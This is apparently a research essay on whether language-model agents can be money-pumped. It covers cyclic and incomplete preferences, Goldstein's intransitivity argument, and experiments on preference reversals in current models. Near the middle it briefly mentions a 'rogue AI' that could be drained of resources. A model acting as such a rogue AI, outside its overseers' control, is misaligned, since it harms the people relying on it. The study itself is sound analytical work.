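| Foresight | Predicts its later choices and works back from them | Not needed if it knows its holdings and which offers remain | Needed | No |
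| Sticking to a plan | Chooses a course of action at the start and follows it | It needs the plan, but not the trades | Needed for a plan fitted to particular offers | Yes, for a general plan such as refusing every trade |
| Refusing to complete a loop | Turns down any trade that returns a camera it used to have and leaves it with less money | Needed | Not needed | No, because the rule has to be checked against a record |

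Edward McClennen called the second escape "resolute choice". As Rabinowicz reads him, McClennen thinks the agent should follow its plan because the plan is a reasonable compromise that serves both what the agent wants now and what it will want later, not merely because the agent once made it.

Gustafsson asks what would make an agent keep to the plan. On the persistent dealer's third and last visit, an agent that has kept B and $100 as planned prefers A with $99, and since no more offers will follow, the dealer can't exploit it afterwards. If it refuses, it acts against its own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. If making the plan changed its preferences so that it no longer wants A, then it has given up its cyclic preferences to avoid exploitation, and the argument against them has succeeded.

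Gustafsson doubts that planning to refuse an offer can make an agent unable to accept it, since people can break their plans. If planning could do this, binding oneself would be an extra option that the original problem did not include, and its drawbacks might be serious enough to rule it out.

The agent might instead value keeping to its plans. Some defenders of resolute choice treat this as a separate, higher-level preference, and others build it into the outcomes, so that "B, as planned" differs from plain B. Gustafsson replies that the higher-level preference should be counted with the agent's other preferences, and that it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for making it are gone. In the last version of resolute choice, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help an agent that prefers A, but it matters for agents that cannot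 compare two options.

These are strong replies to the question of what a rational person would do, but they matter less to a developer who wants to protect the collector's money. The trading program can reject every trade that breaks the plan, whatever the model outputs. Gustafsson is right that this changes the decision problem, but the developer intends to change it.

The most natural way to escape a money pump is to refuse the trade that completes the cycle. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This person can keep these preferences and simply refuse to trade when they notice that someone is pumping them.

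Gustafsson objects that the loss is a sunk cost. When the third camera offer arrives, the agent can no longer keep B with $100. It can have C with $98 or B with $97, and it prefers B. His argument relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice does not depend on parts of the decision tree the agent can no longer reach. He also rejects treating "B when I could have kept it for free" as a different outcome from plain B. If an agent could divide outcomes as finely as it liked, he argues, no series of choices would count as irrational.

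An agent can satisfy separability while remembering every trade, as long as it treats the past as irrelevant to its next choice, so the forum post is slightly too strong in saying that separability means having no memory. A model in a fresh context, however, cannot take earlier trades into account because it has no record of them. One reply to the post defends the memoryless case as a toy problem that illustrates the key issues, but it is also a fairly accurate description of an agent built from stateless calls.

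### The loop condition for an agent without memory

If an agent's answer depends only on which camera it holds and which one the dealer offers, and is the same every time, a diagram can show all its choices. An arrow goes from one camera to another if the agent, holding the first, would pay the dealer's fee to swap it for the second. The dealer can pump this agent exactly when some of the arrows form a loop.

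If there is a loop, the dealer gives the agent one of the cameras in it and makes the offers in the order of the arrows. The agent accepts each one and ends up with the camera it started with and less money. Conversely, suppose someone has pumped the agent through a series of paid swaps. Each accepted swap is an arrow, and together the arrows lead from a camera back to itself, so they contain a loop. In the camera example, the loop is B → A → C → B.

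This assumes that the agent's answers do not change as it loses a few dollars. If the dealer may also offer free swaps, those swaps need arrows too, and he makes money only if at least one arrow in the loop carries a fee. If the agent's answers vary from one call to the next, a patient dealer can use any swap it sometimes accepts. The condition leaves open whether language models have such loops, and whether training on text makes them unavoidable.

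If there is no loop, the cameras can be listed in an order in which every arrow points upwards. At least one camera must have no arrow leading away from it, because otherwise one could follow the arrows forever, which with a limited number of cameras means going round a loop. That camera goes at the top of the list. It is then crossed out along with its arrows, and the same step is repeated with the remaining cameras.

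A fixed ranking protects an agent with no memory from money pumps. If the developer's instructions rank three cameras A, B, C from best to worst, and the agent pays only to move up the list, it can make at most two paid trades, from C to B and from B to A. It doesn't need to know what it traded last week or what the dealer will offer tomorrow, but the ranking must be in every context and the model must follow it.

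Dollar values work even when the fees vary. Suppose the agent values A at $320, B at $300 and C at $290, and accepts a swap only if the gain in value is at least as large as the fee. Writing v for these values, adding up any series of accepted swaps gives

fee₁ + fee₂ + … + feeₖ ≤ v(last camera) − v(first camera).

An agent that starts with C and ends with A can pay at most $30 in total. If the first and last cameras are the same, this limit is zero, so the dealer cannot collect anything. Lanier and colleagues describe a matching result for shopping data: a consumer's purchases contain no money pump if and only if one fixed measure of the value of goods, minus the money spent, could explain all of them.

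The ranking protects the collector's agent, but it also requires the agent to give up its preference for C over A, which it held because C was lighter and had a better battery.

An agent that nobody can pump may still have disorderly preferences. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, show that behaviour can be invulnerable to money pumps while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. An agent that refuses every trade is safe, whatever it says about which camera is better.

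### What a trade record adds

A trade record protects the agent without changing its cyclic preferences. Two added lines in the third request record that the agent started with $100, gave up B and $1 for A on Monday, and gave up A and $1 for C on Tuesday. The instructions also include a rule to refuse any trade that returns a camera the agent has held before and leaves it with less money than it had then. The dealer offers B for C and $1. The agent had B and $100 on Monday and would now have B and $97, so it refuses.

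The loop condition no longer applies, because the agent's answer now depends on its past as well as its holdings. An agent that holds B after three trades may answer the same offer differently from one that has held B all along.

With n cameras, the agent can make at most n − 1 paid trades before every remaining offer is for a camera it has already owned. In the example, this limits the collector's loss to $2. The agent still ends up with C and $98, which it likes less than the B and $100 it started with.

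The record has to go back far enough. If the agent began with a fourth camera, D, and then traded for B, a note that read only "you started with D" would not show that the dealer's latest offer would bring the agent back to B. The record also has to include money, since taking B back with $105 in hand would be a good deal. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models use such a record.

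### Agents that cannot compare two options

So far the agent has had a preference between any two cameras. Now suppose it has a film camera and $100, and the dealer offers a digital camera. The agent has no preference, but it is not indifferent. If it were indifferent, adding or removing a dollar would give it a preference, but this agent still has none when the film camera comes with $99 or $101. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and they call preferences with such gaps incomplete.

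The dealer can try to exploit the gap. He swaps the film camera for the digital one at no charge, then offers the film camera back for $1. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, but together they take the agent from the film camera and $100 to the film camera and $99, which it clearly likes less. Gustafsson points out that the agent might refuse the second trade and keep the digital camera, in which case the dealer has swapped cameras without making any money. Gustafsson then constructs a longer series of trades in which, on his assumptions, an agent with gaps has to pay.

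*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes Elliott Thornley's 2023 reply that the argument depends on how the agent may choose during such a series. Under Thornley's rule, the agent never chooses something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. When the dealer offers the film camera back for $1, the agent remembers that it turned down that camera with $100, so it refuses and keeps the digital one. This is consistent with its preferences, because it has no preference between the digital camera and the film camera with $99.

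Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formalizes the idea as a rule for choosing between plans. The agent considers the plans it finds acceptable at the moment of choice and picks any that was not clearly worse than another of those plans at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids sure losses and does not pass up sure gains, provided that its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Without the rule, an agent with such preferences is still safe from pumps that would force it to lose, even if it never looks ahead, but it can lose by making choices that its preferences allow without requiring.

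Gustafsson would object that the film camera with $100 is no longer available, so it should not affect the second choice. This objection is less convincing here than it was for cyclic preferences, where refusing the last trade meant turning down something the agent preferred. In this case the rule doesn't override any preference, and following it saves the agent a dollar.

Without a record of its past choices, the agent cannot apply the rule. In a fresh context, it learns from the second request only that it has a digital camera and $100, and that the dealer will give it a film camera in exchange for the digital one and $1. It cannot tell that the day before it had the film camera and $100, and swapped that camera for the digital one. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of accepting each such offer, and the dealer repeats each offer until it accepts. Each of the two steps then takes two conversations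 on average, so the collector loses an average of $1 every four conversations, or about $10 in forty. With the record, the agent might make the free swap, but it would then refuse to pay for the film camera however often the dealer asked.

A list of completed trades is not always enough for Thornley's rule. Suppose the agent has the digital camera and $100, and the dealer offers it the film camera plus $5 for the digital camera. The agent refuses, so nothing is added to the list. The next day the dealer offers the film camera without the $5, and the agent accepts. It now has the film camera and $100, when it could have had the same camera and $105. To prevent this, the record has to include the offers the agent refused.

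The agent could instead follow a fixed rule of keeping what it has whenever it cannot compare two options, which needs no record. Every arrow then stands for a strict preference, so a dealer can pump the agent only if those preferences form a loop. But the agent may miss good deals. If another dealer gives the film camera plus $10 to anyone who brings in a digital one, an agent that will not swap its film camera for a digital one never gets the $10.

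## Whether next-word prediction makes cycles unavoidable

A dealer can reliably pump an agent without memory only if the agent's choices form a loop, and a fixed ranking rules loops out. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that language models cannot avoid such loops when they answer separate prompts, because they choose words by how likely each is to come next. He concludes that a model's preferences are "guaranteed to be intransitive", however much data and computing power go into it. The paper has no date but cites work from 2024, and PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' publications, lists it without a journal.

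### The two assumptions

Goldstein first assumes that the model's probabilities are consistent with the meanings of sentences, which he calls semantic coherence. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 after "Is A true?", then "no" should have a probability of 0.7 after "Is A not true?". He thinks an ideally rational model would meet this condition but acknowledges that real models sometimes don't. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could not identify the first woman to travel to space. Goldstein notes that GPT-4 made this kind of mistake much less often than GPT-3.

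Goldstein also assumes that the model is uncertain about how likely things are, or about which option it would choose. A model that learned from people who disagree will give some probability to several answers. For forecasts, he calls a model "sufficiently uncertain" if it spreads its probability over several complete sets of forecasts and gives the most likely set less than 0.5.

### A cycle from four orderings

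Goldstein's main example has three options and four possible orderings of them. The table shows which orderings support each step of the cycle.

| Ordering, best to worst | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | yes | no | yes |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | no | no | yes |
| Total for "yes" | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

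Goldstein's prose puts the first total at 0.8, but the orderings in his own table add up to 0.6.

If the software always picks the likeliest answer, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. None of the four orderings contains a cycle. The cycle appears because the model answers each question separately, and a different group of orderings determines the likeliest answer each time.

Majority voting can produce a cycle in the same way, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the 18th century. If four voters out of ten have the first ordering and two have each of the other three, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by six votes to four.

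### The casino

In Goldstein's second example, the prompt gives the model $1,000 to play with in a casino and describes a bet that pays $100 if some claim is true. The model has to name the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet. It gets this question in separate prompts for A, B and "A or B", where A and B cannot both be true. Its probabilities come from three hypotheses about the chances.

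| Hypothesis | Probability | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Price from the likeliest answer | | $30 | $40 | $30 |
| Price from the weighted average | | $21 | $25 | $46 |

For A alone and for B alone, the three hypotheses give three different answers, so the first hypothesis's answer has the most weight, 0.4. For "A or B", the second and third hypotheses both give 30 percent, so that answer outweighs the first hypothesis's by 0.6 to 0.4.

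The model therefore buys the bet on A for $30 and the bet on B for $40, and sells the bet on "A or B" for $30. As in the horse race, the payouts cancel out whatever happens, so the model loses $40.

According to Goldstein, a person unsure of the chances would use the weighted averages in the last row as prices. Since $21 and $25 add up to $46, the same three bets would then cost nothing overall.

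Goldstein points out that the bookmaker does not need more information than the model has. This is true of information about A and B, but only the bookmaker sees the whole series, as with the camera trades.

### The likeliest answer and the random draw

Commercial chatbots usually sample their answers instead. Goldstein thinks sampling makes the problem worse, because a model that samples can be money-pumped if it gives some probability to two different orderings.

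His explanation, that the model can follow one ordering for two of the questions and the other ordering for the third, works for only some pairs of orderings. If the two orderings are A > B > C and B > A > C, C comes last in both, so answering each of the three questions once can never produce a cycle. A dealer can still make money by charging the model to swap B for A in one conversation and A for B in another, repeating each offer until the model accepts. But this exploits random variation in the model's choice between two goods, and any agent that sometimes changes its mind would show the same variation.

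With Goldstein's own four orderings, the camera collector loses less when the model samples its answers. The model then accepts each trade with probability 0.6, like the weakly cyclic agent described earlier, and loses an average of 60 cents per conversation at a fee of $1. A model that always gives the most likely answer accepts every trade and loses $1 per conversation. Sampling exposes more models to some loss, but it does not always increase the loss.

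In the casino, three randomly drawn prices add up correctly only about 17 percent of the time, but over many draws they average $21, $25 and $46, the same prices as in the last row of the table. A developer could therefore get consistent prices from Goldstein's model by asking each question many times and taking the mean. This does not work for the choices between pairs, because each step of the cycle still wins 60 percent of the time however often the model is asked.

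### How much disagreement a cycle needs

Goldstein says that a model will have a cycle somewhere if it spreads its probability over enough orderings, but the spread also has to have the right pattern. If one ordering has more than half the probability, the most likely answer to every comparison follows that ordering, so this kind of pump won't work on the model, even if the other orderings together have 49 percent.

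A cycle among the most likely answers also requires at least one fairly close choice, in which the favoured option has a probability of two-thirds or less. This follows from the triangle inequality, under which the probabilities of the three steps cannot add up to more than 2.

Even widely spread probabilities usually produce a ranking when there are only three options. A standard result in voting theory is that if someone divided the probability among the six possible orderings at random, with every division equally likely, the most likely answers would form a cycle in one case out of 16. A larger set of goods offers more chances for a cycle, but real preferences are not random, and most orderings may rank the same cameras highly. Goldstein accepts that much depends on whether a model's uncertainty is limited to orderings that are largely the same.

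Wasson and colleagues collected moral choices that give some idea of how real models compare. They tested five models on 12 sets of questions each, with seven moral principles in every set. In 36 of the 60 sets, the most likely answers fitted a single ranking, while the other 24 contained at least one cycle. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

Goldstein's explanation does not fit most of these results. If the models' probabilities respected meaning in the way he assumes, some mixture of rankings should have reproduced those probabilities, but one did so in only 13 of the 60 sets. Wasson and colleagues also took the answers from the first word, before any reasoning. Their task, choosing the worse of two moral violations, is quite different from paying for a camera.

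### Training after pre-training

After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further, for example to give answers that people prefer. Goldstein considers this training irrelevant because the model still produces probabilities for words. But the training can change those probabilities and so remove the uncertainty that his argument depends on.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes training an open model to follow a formula that values investments by their return and risk. The model's choices closely matched the attitude to risk it was trained to have. Such a formula also ranks the options, because it gives each one a value.

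Removing the uncertainty is not enough, because a model can be sure of each answer and still contradict itself. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) tested small open models with questions in Russian and English. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, was nearly certain on most items. Yet bets on reworded or negated claims about which mountain was higher or which river was longer gave a median sure profit of 43 to 48 cents per dollar staked, out of a possible 50. A bettor can exploit this model even though it fails Goldstein's first assumption and not his second.

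Dragonevskiy then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could make from its answers and a reward for correct answers about known facts. The median profit from betting on a claim and its negation fell from about 24 cents per dollar to less than a fifth of a cent. The model answered 85 percent of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83 percent for a version trained on the facts alone. The method was less stable on the 7B model, where one of four training runs ended with a model about as accurate on factual questions as a coin toss.

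Training can also help even when it doesn't target consistency. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its forecasts also became harder to exploit.

### Reasoning before answering

Goldstein distinguishes choosing an action for its expected value from choosing the words most likely to follow a question about actions. He argues that word probabilities cannot serve as values because the two combine differently. When A and B are incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, but the expected value of "A or B" is a weighted average of their values.

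A model that reasons in writing may be able to use the second task to do the first. In the casino, it could write down the three hypotheses, weight them and work out the averages. After that calculation, "$21" is by far the most likely next piece of text. For the cameras, it could average each one's position over the four orderings. The average is exactly 2 for all three cameras, so the model would have no reason to pay for any swap.

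This works across conversations only if the model generates the same hypotheses and weights each time. If it generates different ones when the question is about "A or B", its prices may again fail to add up.

The evidence on whether reasoning makes models more consistent is mixed. Andrews, Tak and colleagues (2026) found that models complied with the axioms of rational choice substantially better when they used more reasoning. Paleka and colleagues (2025) still found many inconsistent forecasts from models that reasoned at length. *Sparks of Rationality* reports that reasoning models tended to maximise expected money in economic tasks without being told to. Maximising expected money gives a ranking of gambles with known payoffs, but it is less useful for choosing between a light camera and one that takes better pictures.

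Goldstein discusses a related objection, that a model might have consistent beliefs and goals hidden inside it. He imagines a person trapped in a language model who can control only its word probabilities. He says this person might be perfectly rational but could not stop the model from accepting the losing bets in the casino. Yet someone with full control of the probabilities could put nearly all the probability on $21, $25 and $46. Goldstein's argument against such extreme probabilities depends on how models are trained.

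### The cost in predictive accuracy

Goldstein considers two ways a model could make its answers consistent. It could stop respecting meaning, or it could become nearly certain of its answers. He argues that either change would make it worse at predicting text.

Suppose A and B are incompatible and "yes" has a probability of 0.4 for each, so it has a probability of 0.8 for "A or B". The most likely answers to A, B and "A or B" are then no, no and yes, which contradict each other. The model could avoid this by treating A and B as basic questions and deriving its answer to the third from them. It would then have to give "no" a probability of at least 0.51 on the third question, although the answer in its training text is "yes" about 80 percent of the time.

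Training penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the word that actually came next. On the third question, the change would raise the average penalty from 0.72 to 1.02 bits, or by about 41 percent. But lowering the probability of C over A from 0.6 to 0.49 is enough to break the preference cycle, and it raises the penalty on that question by less than 4 percent. Later training could easily outweigh such a small increase. Goldstein does not claim that the added penalty makes consistency impossible, and he leaves its size to future experiments.

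On near-certainty, he replies that training includes a term that discourages extreme predictions, and that varied text calls for intermediate probabilities anyway. This is a good reason to expect uncertainty in a model trained only to predict text, but a weaker one once a company trains the model further for something else.

Predicting text accurately is also different from predicting the world accurately. Dragonevskiy extends a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues to prove that replacing inconsistent probabilities with the nearest consistent ones reduces their total squared error whatever happens. In the casino, the nearest consistent prices to $30, $40 and $30 are about $16.70, $26.70 and $43.30. Treated as probabilities, they reduce the total squared error by about 0.05 whether A, B or neither is true. This correction would improve the model's forecasts but make it worse at imitating people.

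Goldstein expects accurate text prediction to push models towards respecting meaning. Dragonevskiy gives a case where it pushes them away from it. Two authors write equal amounts, one asserting a claim and the other denying it, and they tend to write in different styles. A perfect predictor uses the style of a question to guess which author would be answering. If the guess is right 70 percent of the time, the predictor prices a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true at 70 cents when asked in one style and 30 cents when asked in the other. A bettor can buy at 30 cents, sell at 70 and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true.

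More data would not help, because this predictor is already perfect. Dragonevskiy attributes the problem to the training objective rather than the architecture, since nothing in ordinary text prediction compares answers to the same question across contexts. Style is evidence of who is writing, so it makes sense to use it when predicting text. It becomes a problem when people use the predictor to answer questions whose style has nothing to do with whether the claim is true.

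*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) also predicts that language models are vulnerable to Dutch books, because they handle negation badly and fail to recognize when two sentences mean the same thing. So failing Goldstein's first assumption does not protect a model from Dutch books.

### What the argument proves

Goldstein proves that a model has cyclic preferences if it respects meaning, always gives the most likely answer to separate prompts, and divides its probability among orderings in a pattern like the one in his table. The casino result needs a similar pattern, in which the less likely hypotheses disagree about A and about B but agree about "A or B". He does not prove that every next-word predictor fits these patterns. For example, no dealer can use these three goods to pump a next-word predictor that gives probability 0.9 to the ordering A, B, C and always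 picks the most likely answer.

For models that sample, the result is less specific to language models, because a dealer who can repeat offers will profit from any agent that sometimes swaps in both directions, including a forgetful person. No agent can be expected to be perfectly consistent, either. *Logical Induction* (2016) explains that a bookmaker can exploit someone by knowing a single logical fact that they don't, so avoiding every Dutch book would require knowing all of logic. Goldstein answers that people make mistakes while trying to get what they want, whereas a model's inconsistencies follow directly from how it chooses its words. This argument is much less convincing for a model that works out a value before it answers.

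Goldstein limits his result to separate prompts and allows that there might be a coherent agent within one conversation even if the underlying model is not one. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), which does not cite the earlier paper, Goldstein and Levinstein still call instability across prompts potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each session might be a different agent, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varying answers.

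Goldstein also proposes that people could use this weakness to drain a rogue AI of its resources by offering it the same losing trades again and again. This would work only if the AI had cyclic preferences among things it controls and kept no record of what it had already traded away.

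## Experiments on choices and prices asked for separately

No published experiment appears to have taken a language model through a complete paid cycle with every trade in a fresh context. Most of the evidence comes from studies that ask a model separate questions, such as which of two gambles it prefers or what price it would put on each, and then check whether the answers are consistent. When they aren't, a researcher can work out which trades a dealer should offer, but the inconsistency doesn't show that the model would accept all of them.

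Separate questions are a good substitute for part of a cross-conversation pump, because a model answering one question has no more history to go on than a model receiving one offer. But the model loses nothing by naming a favourite, since it owns no camera, has no budget to spend and pays no fee for the swap. Most of these studies also lack single-conversation runs for comparison, so they cannot show how many inconsistencies the model would have avoided if it had seen its earlier answers.

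### Money pumps built from a model's own orderings

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper probably came closest with *Dutch books and money pumps*, which they presented at a conference on human and artificial rationality in Paris in 2025. According to Andrews's summary, they observed intransitive preference orderings in language models and showed that a trader could exploit them with money pumps. Andrews does not mention how they asked for the preferences, how much the models lost or whether each trade had its own context. His summary supports the claim that the orderings contained loops, but it doesn't establish whether a model would pay for each trade around a loop.

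They also tried a repair that Andrews describes as post-processing, in which software corrects the model's outputs without changing the model. A simple repair of this kind would reverse the weakest step in each cycle. Suppose a model chooses camera A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 80 percent of the time and C over A 60 percent of the time. The software would keep the first two preferences and reverse the third, which gives the ranking A, B, C. Like any fixed ranking, this would protect an agent without memory, but it contradicts the model's usual choice between C and A. The developer also has to collect the model's answers in advance.

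### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The best evidence from separate calls is about preference reversals. A preference reversal is choosing one gamble over another but putting a higher price on the rejected one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first studied this in people in 1971. In their pairs, one gamble, P, has a high probability of a small prize and the other, D, has a low probability of a large one. P might be an 80 percent chance of $6 and D a 20 percent chance of $24, each worth $4.80 on average. People often choose P but ask for more money to give up D.

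According to *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), researchers usually test whether people's choices and prices conflict systematically by comparing the share of people who choose the safer gamble but price the riskier one higher with the share who do the opposite. If people were only making random mistakes, one would often expect the two shares to be similar.

A preregistered experiment in 2026 applied the method to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of P and D gambles, some with nearly equal average payoffs and others with one gamble worth modestly more, plus eight pairs that served as checks. Each pair had three questions, each put to the model in a separate stateless call: which gamble it preferred, its selling price for P and its selling price for D. The experiment repeated each question 10 times for every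 combination of three prompt formats and two reasoning settings, the model's lowest and highest. Across all 36 pairs and four models, this came to 25,920 calls.

Because the answers came from separate calls, no single call contained a reversal. The experiment instead calculated how often a randomly drawn choice would disagree with randomly drawn prices. Let c be the share of choices that went to P, and v the probability that P's price was higher than D's, with ties split evenly. Then

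inconsistency rate = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The first term covers the classic reversal, in which the model chooses P but prices D higher, and the second covers the opposite case. Suppose a model chooses P in 8 of 10 calls, and P has the higher price in 35 percent of the possible pairings of prices. The inconsistency rate is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59 percent.

Some of that disagreement could come from how the calls happen to be paired, so the results also include a lower bound, which is the disagreement that would remain if choices and prices were matched as favourably as possible. In the example, 80 of every 100 choices favour P but only 35 of every 100 price comparisons do. At most 35 pairs can agree on P and 20 on D, so at least 45 must disagree however they are matched. The lower bound is the difference between c and v, ignoring the sign.

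The table gives averages for the main prompt format, with probabilities written as decimals. The last column shows calculated values for a hypothetical agent that chooses between the two gambles by coin toss and prices them at random.

| Measure | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% | 50% |
| Chose P, priced D higher | 38.9% | 25.4% | 25% |
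| Chose D, priced P higher | 9.5% | 5.3% | 25% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% | about 16% |

An agent with no preferences at all would reach 50 percent, so the figure of 48.4 percent is less striking than it looks. The lower bound for such an agent would also be above zero, because with only 10 answers to each question, c and v will differ by chance, on average by about 16 percentage points.

The direction of the disagreement is better evidence. A random agent would produce both kinds of reversal equally often, but the models produced the classic kind more than four times as often as the other. Subtracting the share of the other kind from the share of the classic kind gives the average difference between c and v, in which chance differences would mostly cancel out. The models chose P about 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher at the lowest reasoning settings, and about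 20 points more often at the highest.

The eight check pairs address another possible explanation, that the models could not compare gambles or misread the format. In each pair, one gamble dominated the other, as an 80 percent chance of $6 dominates a 70 percent chance of $5. The inconsistency rate was low for these pairs. The models were inconsistent mainly when one gamble had the better odds and the other had the bigger prize.

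All four models became more consistent at their highest reasoning setting, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. Average visible output rose from about 47 tokens to 452, which may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation because Gemini's visible answers became slightly shorter. Refusals and formatting don't explain the results, since no model refused outright, only nine answers could not be parsed, and the two gambles appeared in each order equally often.

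Psychologists often explain preference reversals in humans by saying that people focus on the dollar amounts when naming a price and on the odds when choosing. The same could be true of language models. They may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of these famous experiments in their training text, in which case less familiar gambles might produce fewer reversals. The 2026 experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

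More capable models may still have biased preferences. Bini, Cong and colleagues found that larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers to preference questions, whereas advanced models often answered questions about beliefs rationally. Telling a model to make rational decisions reduced its biases.

### From a reversal to a pump

A dealer can turn the classic reversal into a cycle by using money as one of the goods. Suppose an agent owns D and has $10. It prefers P to D, but it gives a selling price of $4 for P and $6 for D.

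| Trade, each in a fresh context | Holdings afterwards | What the 2026 experiment asked |
|---|---|---|
| Start | D and $10 | – |
| Swap D for P | P and $10 | Which gamble the model prefers |
| Sell P for $4 | $14 | The selling price of P |
| Buy D for $6 | D and $8 | Nothing about buying |

The agent has its original gamble back and $2 less. Nobody has played either gamble, so the loss is certain whatever their outcomes.

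The last trade is the least certain, because an agent that would sell D for no less than $6 might not pay $6 to get it. People typically ask more for something they own than they would pay for the same thing, which economists call the endowment effect. If this agent would pay only $3.50 for D, a dealer who had bought P for $4 would lose 50 cents. The dealer makes money only if the agent will pay more for D than it accepts for P. A follow-up experiment could test this with one more question per pair.

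Models may differ from people here. *Sparks of Rationality*, by Tak and colleagues, reports a reversed endowment effect in its experiments with reasoning models, which relied mainly on the small open model Qwen3-4B. An agent that would pay more for a gamble than it would ask when selling it can be exploited with just one gamble. If it buys D at $6 and sells it back at $5, the dealer makes $1 each round. The four larger models in the preference-reversal experiment may not behave the same way.

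If the models would buy at their stated selling prices, however, the dealer making three random calls, one for a choice and two for prices, would find a profitable cycle starting from D about 39 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 25 percent at the highest. The published averages do not show how many dollars each cycle would bring in or how many pairs a model reverses reliably. For example, a model that chose P 95 percent of the time and priced it higher 65 percent of the time would have a gap of 30 points, even though it would usually favour P in both choices and prices.

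The experiment also had no runs with all three questions in one conversation. With its earlier answers in view, a model might adjust its prices to remove the conflict, or it might make the same mistake. Without that comparison, the results cannot show how much of the problem comes from forgetting.

Preference reversals also show that an agent can pass transitivity tests and still be open to a money pump. Any set of fixed prices ranks the gambles transitively, and the agent's choices may be transitive too. But if the two rankings differ, a dealer who can switch between asking the agent to choose and asking it to name a price can still pump it.

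### Prices for goods and prices for swaps

A similar test has models act for someone else, as the camera agent does for the collector. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a person's description of the flight, apartment or hotel room they wanted. They asked the models for the most that person would pay for an item. They also named two offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Each answer came from an independent call.

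A model's answers about prices should agree with its answers about choices. Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay at most $180 for hotel room X and $230 for room Y. The traveller should then be indifferent between the rooms when Y costs $50 more than X. If the model instead puts that difference at $20, a dealer can exploit the $30 discrepancy. He first offers an agent that holds Y a swap for X plus $21, which should look attractive because the agent values Y at only $20 more than X when asked to choose. He then buys X for $180 and sells Y back for $230, so the agent ends up with Y and $29 less.

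Ford and colleagues asked about buying, so their results are evidence that the agent would pay $230 for Y, but not that it would sell X for $180. The evidence for the pump based on preference reversals has the opposite gap.

Ford and colleagues also checked whether answers about swaps were consistent by comparing a direct swap with the same swap in stages. If Y is worth $20 more than X, and Z is worth $30 more than Y, then Z should be worth $50 more than X. If a model's direct answer is $35 instead, the dealer can exploit it with a cycle made up entirely of swaps. The dealer collects $20 and then $30 as the agent moves from X to Y to Z, and pays it $35 to go back to X. The agent loses $15, provided that it values a swap the same in both directions. This closely resembles the camera pump, with the fees taken from the model's own answers.

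Averaging repeated answers reduces random variation, so the tests measure the disagreement that persists. Ford and colleagues found the set of dollar values that best fitted the average answers, then measured how far the answers were from it. The method doesn't assume which features of a flight or hotel room matter, but it does assume that an item's value to the person doesn't depend on how much money they have left. Across the six models, they found large, persistent inconsistencies, particularly between the two kinds of question. A dealer would therefore probably do better by mixing the two kinds than by using swaps alone.

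Earlier shopping experiments had found more consistent choices. Andrews describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods at varying prices. On an efficiency index where 1 means fully consistent choices, it averaged above 0.997 in all four areas tested (risk, time, social preferences and food). Roughly speaking, shrinking the budgets by less than 0.3 percent would have removed the contradictions. Andrews points out that the tests had only two goods and relatively few budgets, so tests with more of each might find more violations. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a specialist role, such as "biotechnology expert", made its budget choices substantially less consistent.

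### Cycles in choices between pairs

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), the earliest transitivity test considered here, is mainly of historical interest. It ran choice experiments designed for people on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models' choices were generally transitive, and all the violations came from versions trained for chat or for following instructions. Such training therefore does not automatically make a model's choices more transitive.

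The broadest recent test is *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026). It asked 20 models which of two questions they would rather answer, or which of two work tasks they would rather do, and had them start on the one they picked. Each prompt contained one pair and no earlier choices. The models had to act on their choices, but they made no paid trades. Simon Goldstein, who argued that language models are bound to have intransitive preferences, is one of the paper's five authors.

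In the question-answering test, every model faced 900 pairs, which form 2,400 sets of three. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. The correlation between a model's score on a capability index and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67. This finding only partly fits Goldstein's argument. Cycles may never disappear completely, but they become rarer in more capable models, so a dealer has fewer to find.

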